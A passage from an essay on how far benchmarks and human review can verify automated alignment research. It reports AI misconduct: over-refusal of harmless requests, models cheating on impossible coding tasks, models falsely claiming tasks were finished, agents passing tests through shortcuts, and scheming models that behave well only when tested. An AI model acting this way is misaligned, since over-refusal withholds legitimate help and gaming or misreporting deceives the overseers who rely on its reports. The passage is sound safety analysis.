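The paper's wording is easier to defend. If a benchmark is fixed in advance, a persuasive agent cannot talk a reviewer into accepting a bad result. But people still chose the benchmarks, decided what counted as the same failure, and checked about 25 examples from each. Some of the benchmarks also use a language model as a grader. Human judgement therefore still matters, but most of it comes before the search. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their evaluations are only proxies for how a deployed model would behave, and that their results may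 not extend to research that is hard to supervise.

Their reply is convincing for failures that people can recognise. An expert can usually tell from reading the responses whether an answer to a jailbreak gives dangerous help and whether a refusal to answer a harmless question was reasonable. Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, similarly argues that much empirical alignment research resembles normal science, which people have a fairly good record of evaluating. The over-refusal results support this view, since Chen and colleagues anticipated the fault and built a check that caught it.

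The reply does not apply to scheming, where a model may behave well because it is being tested. Nobody has a trusted answer to check a scheming benchmark against, and a second benchmark may depend on the same assumption as the first.

*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) argues that benchmarking complex alignment is circular. If researchers could reliably measure the gap between a proxy and the true goal, they could use that measurement to build a better proxy. This is a good argument against treating any benchmark as proof of alignment. Benchmarks can still be useful, because researchers don't need a complete definition of safety to see that a model that refuses 94% of harmless requests has a problem.

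Bowkis and colleagues make a mostly theoretical case, and the errors they cite from current models are ones that people caught. For example, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing such tasks 29% of the time. These figures show that models often produce misleading work, but not how often that work goes undetected. Wen and colleagues came closer to observing the predicted failure, because their agents used shortcuts that surprised the researchers and passed the shifted tests. The researchers still found those shortcuts by examining how the methods worked, which will be harder if future agents produce methods that people cannot follow.
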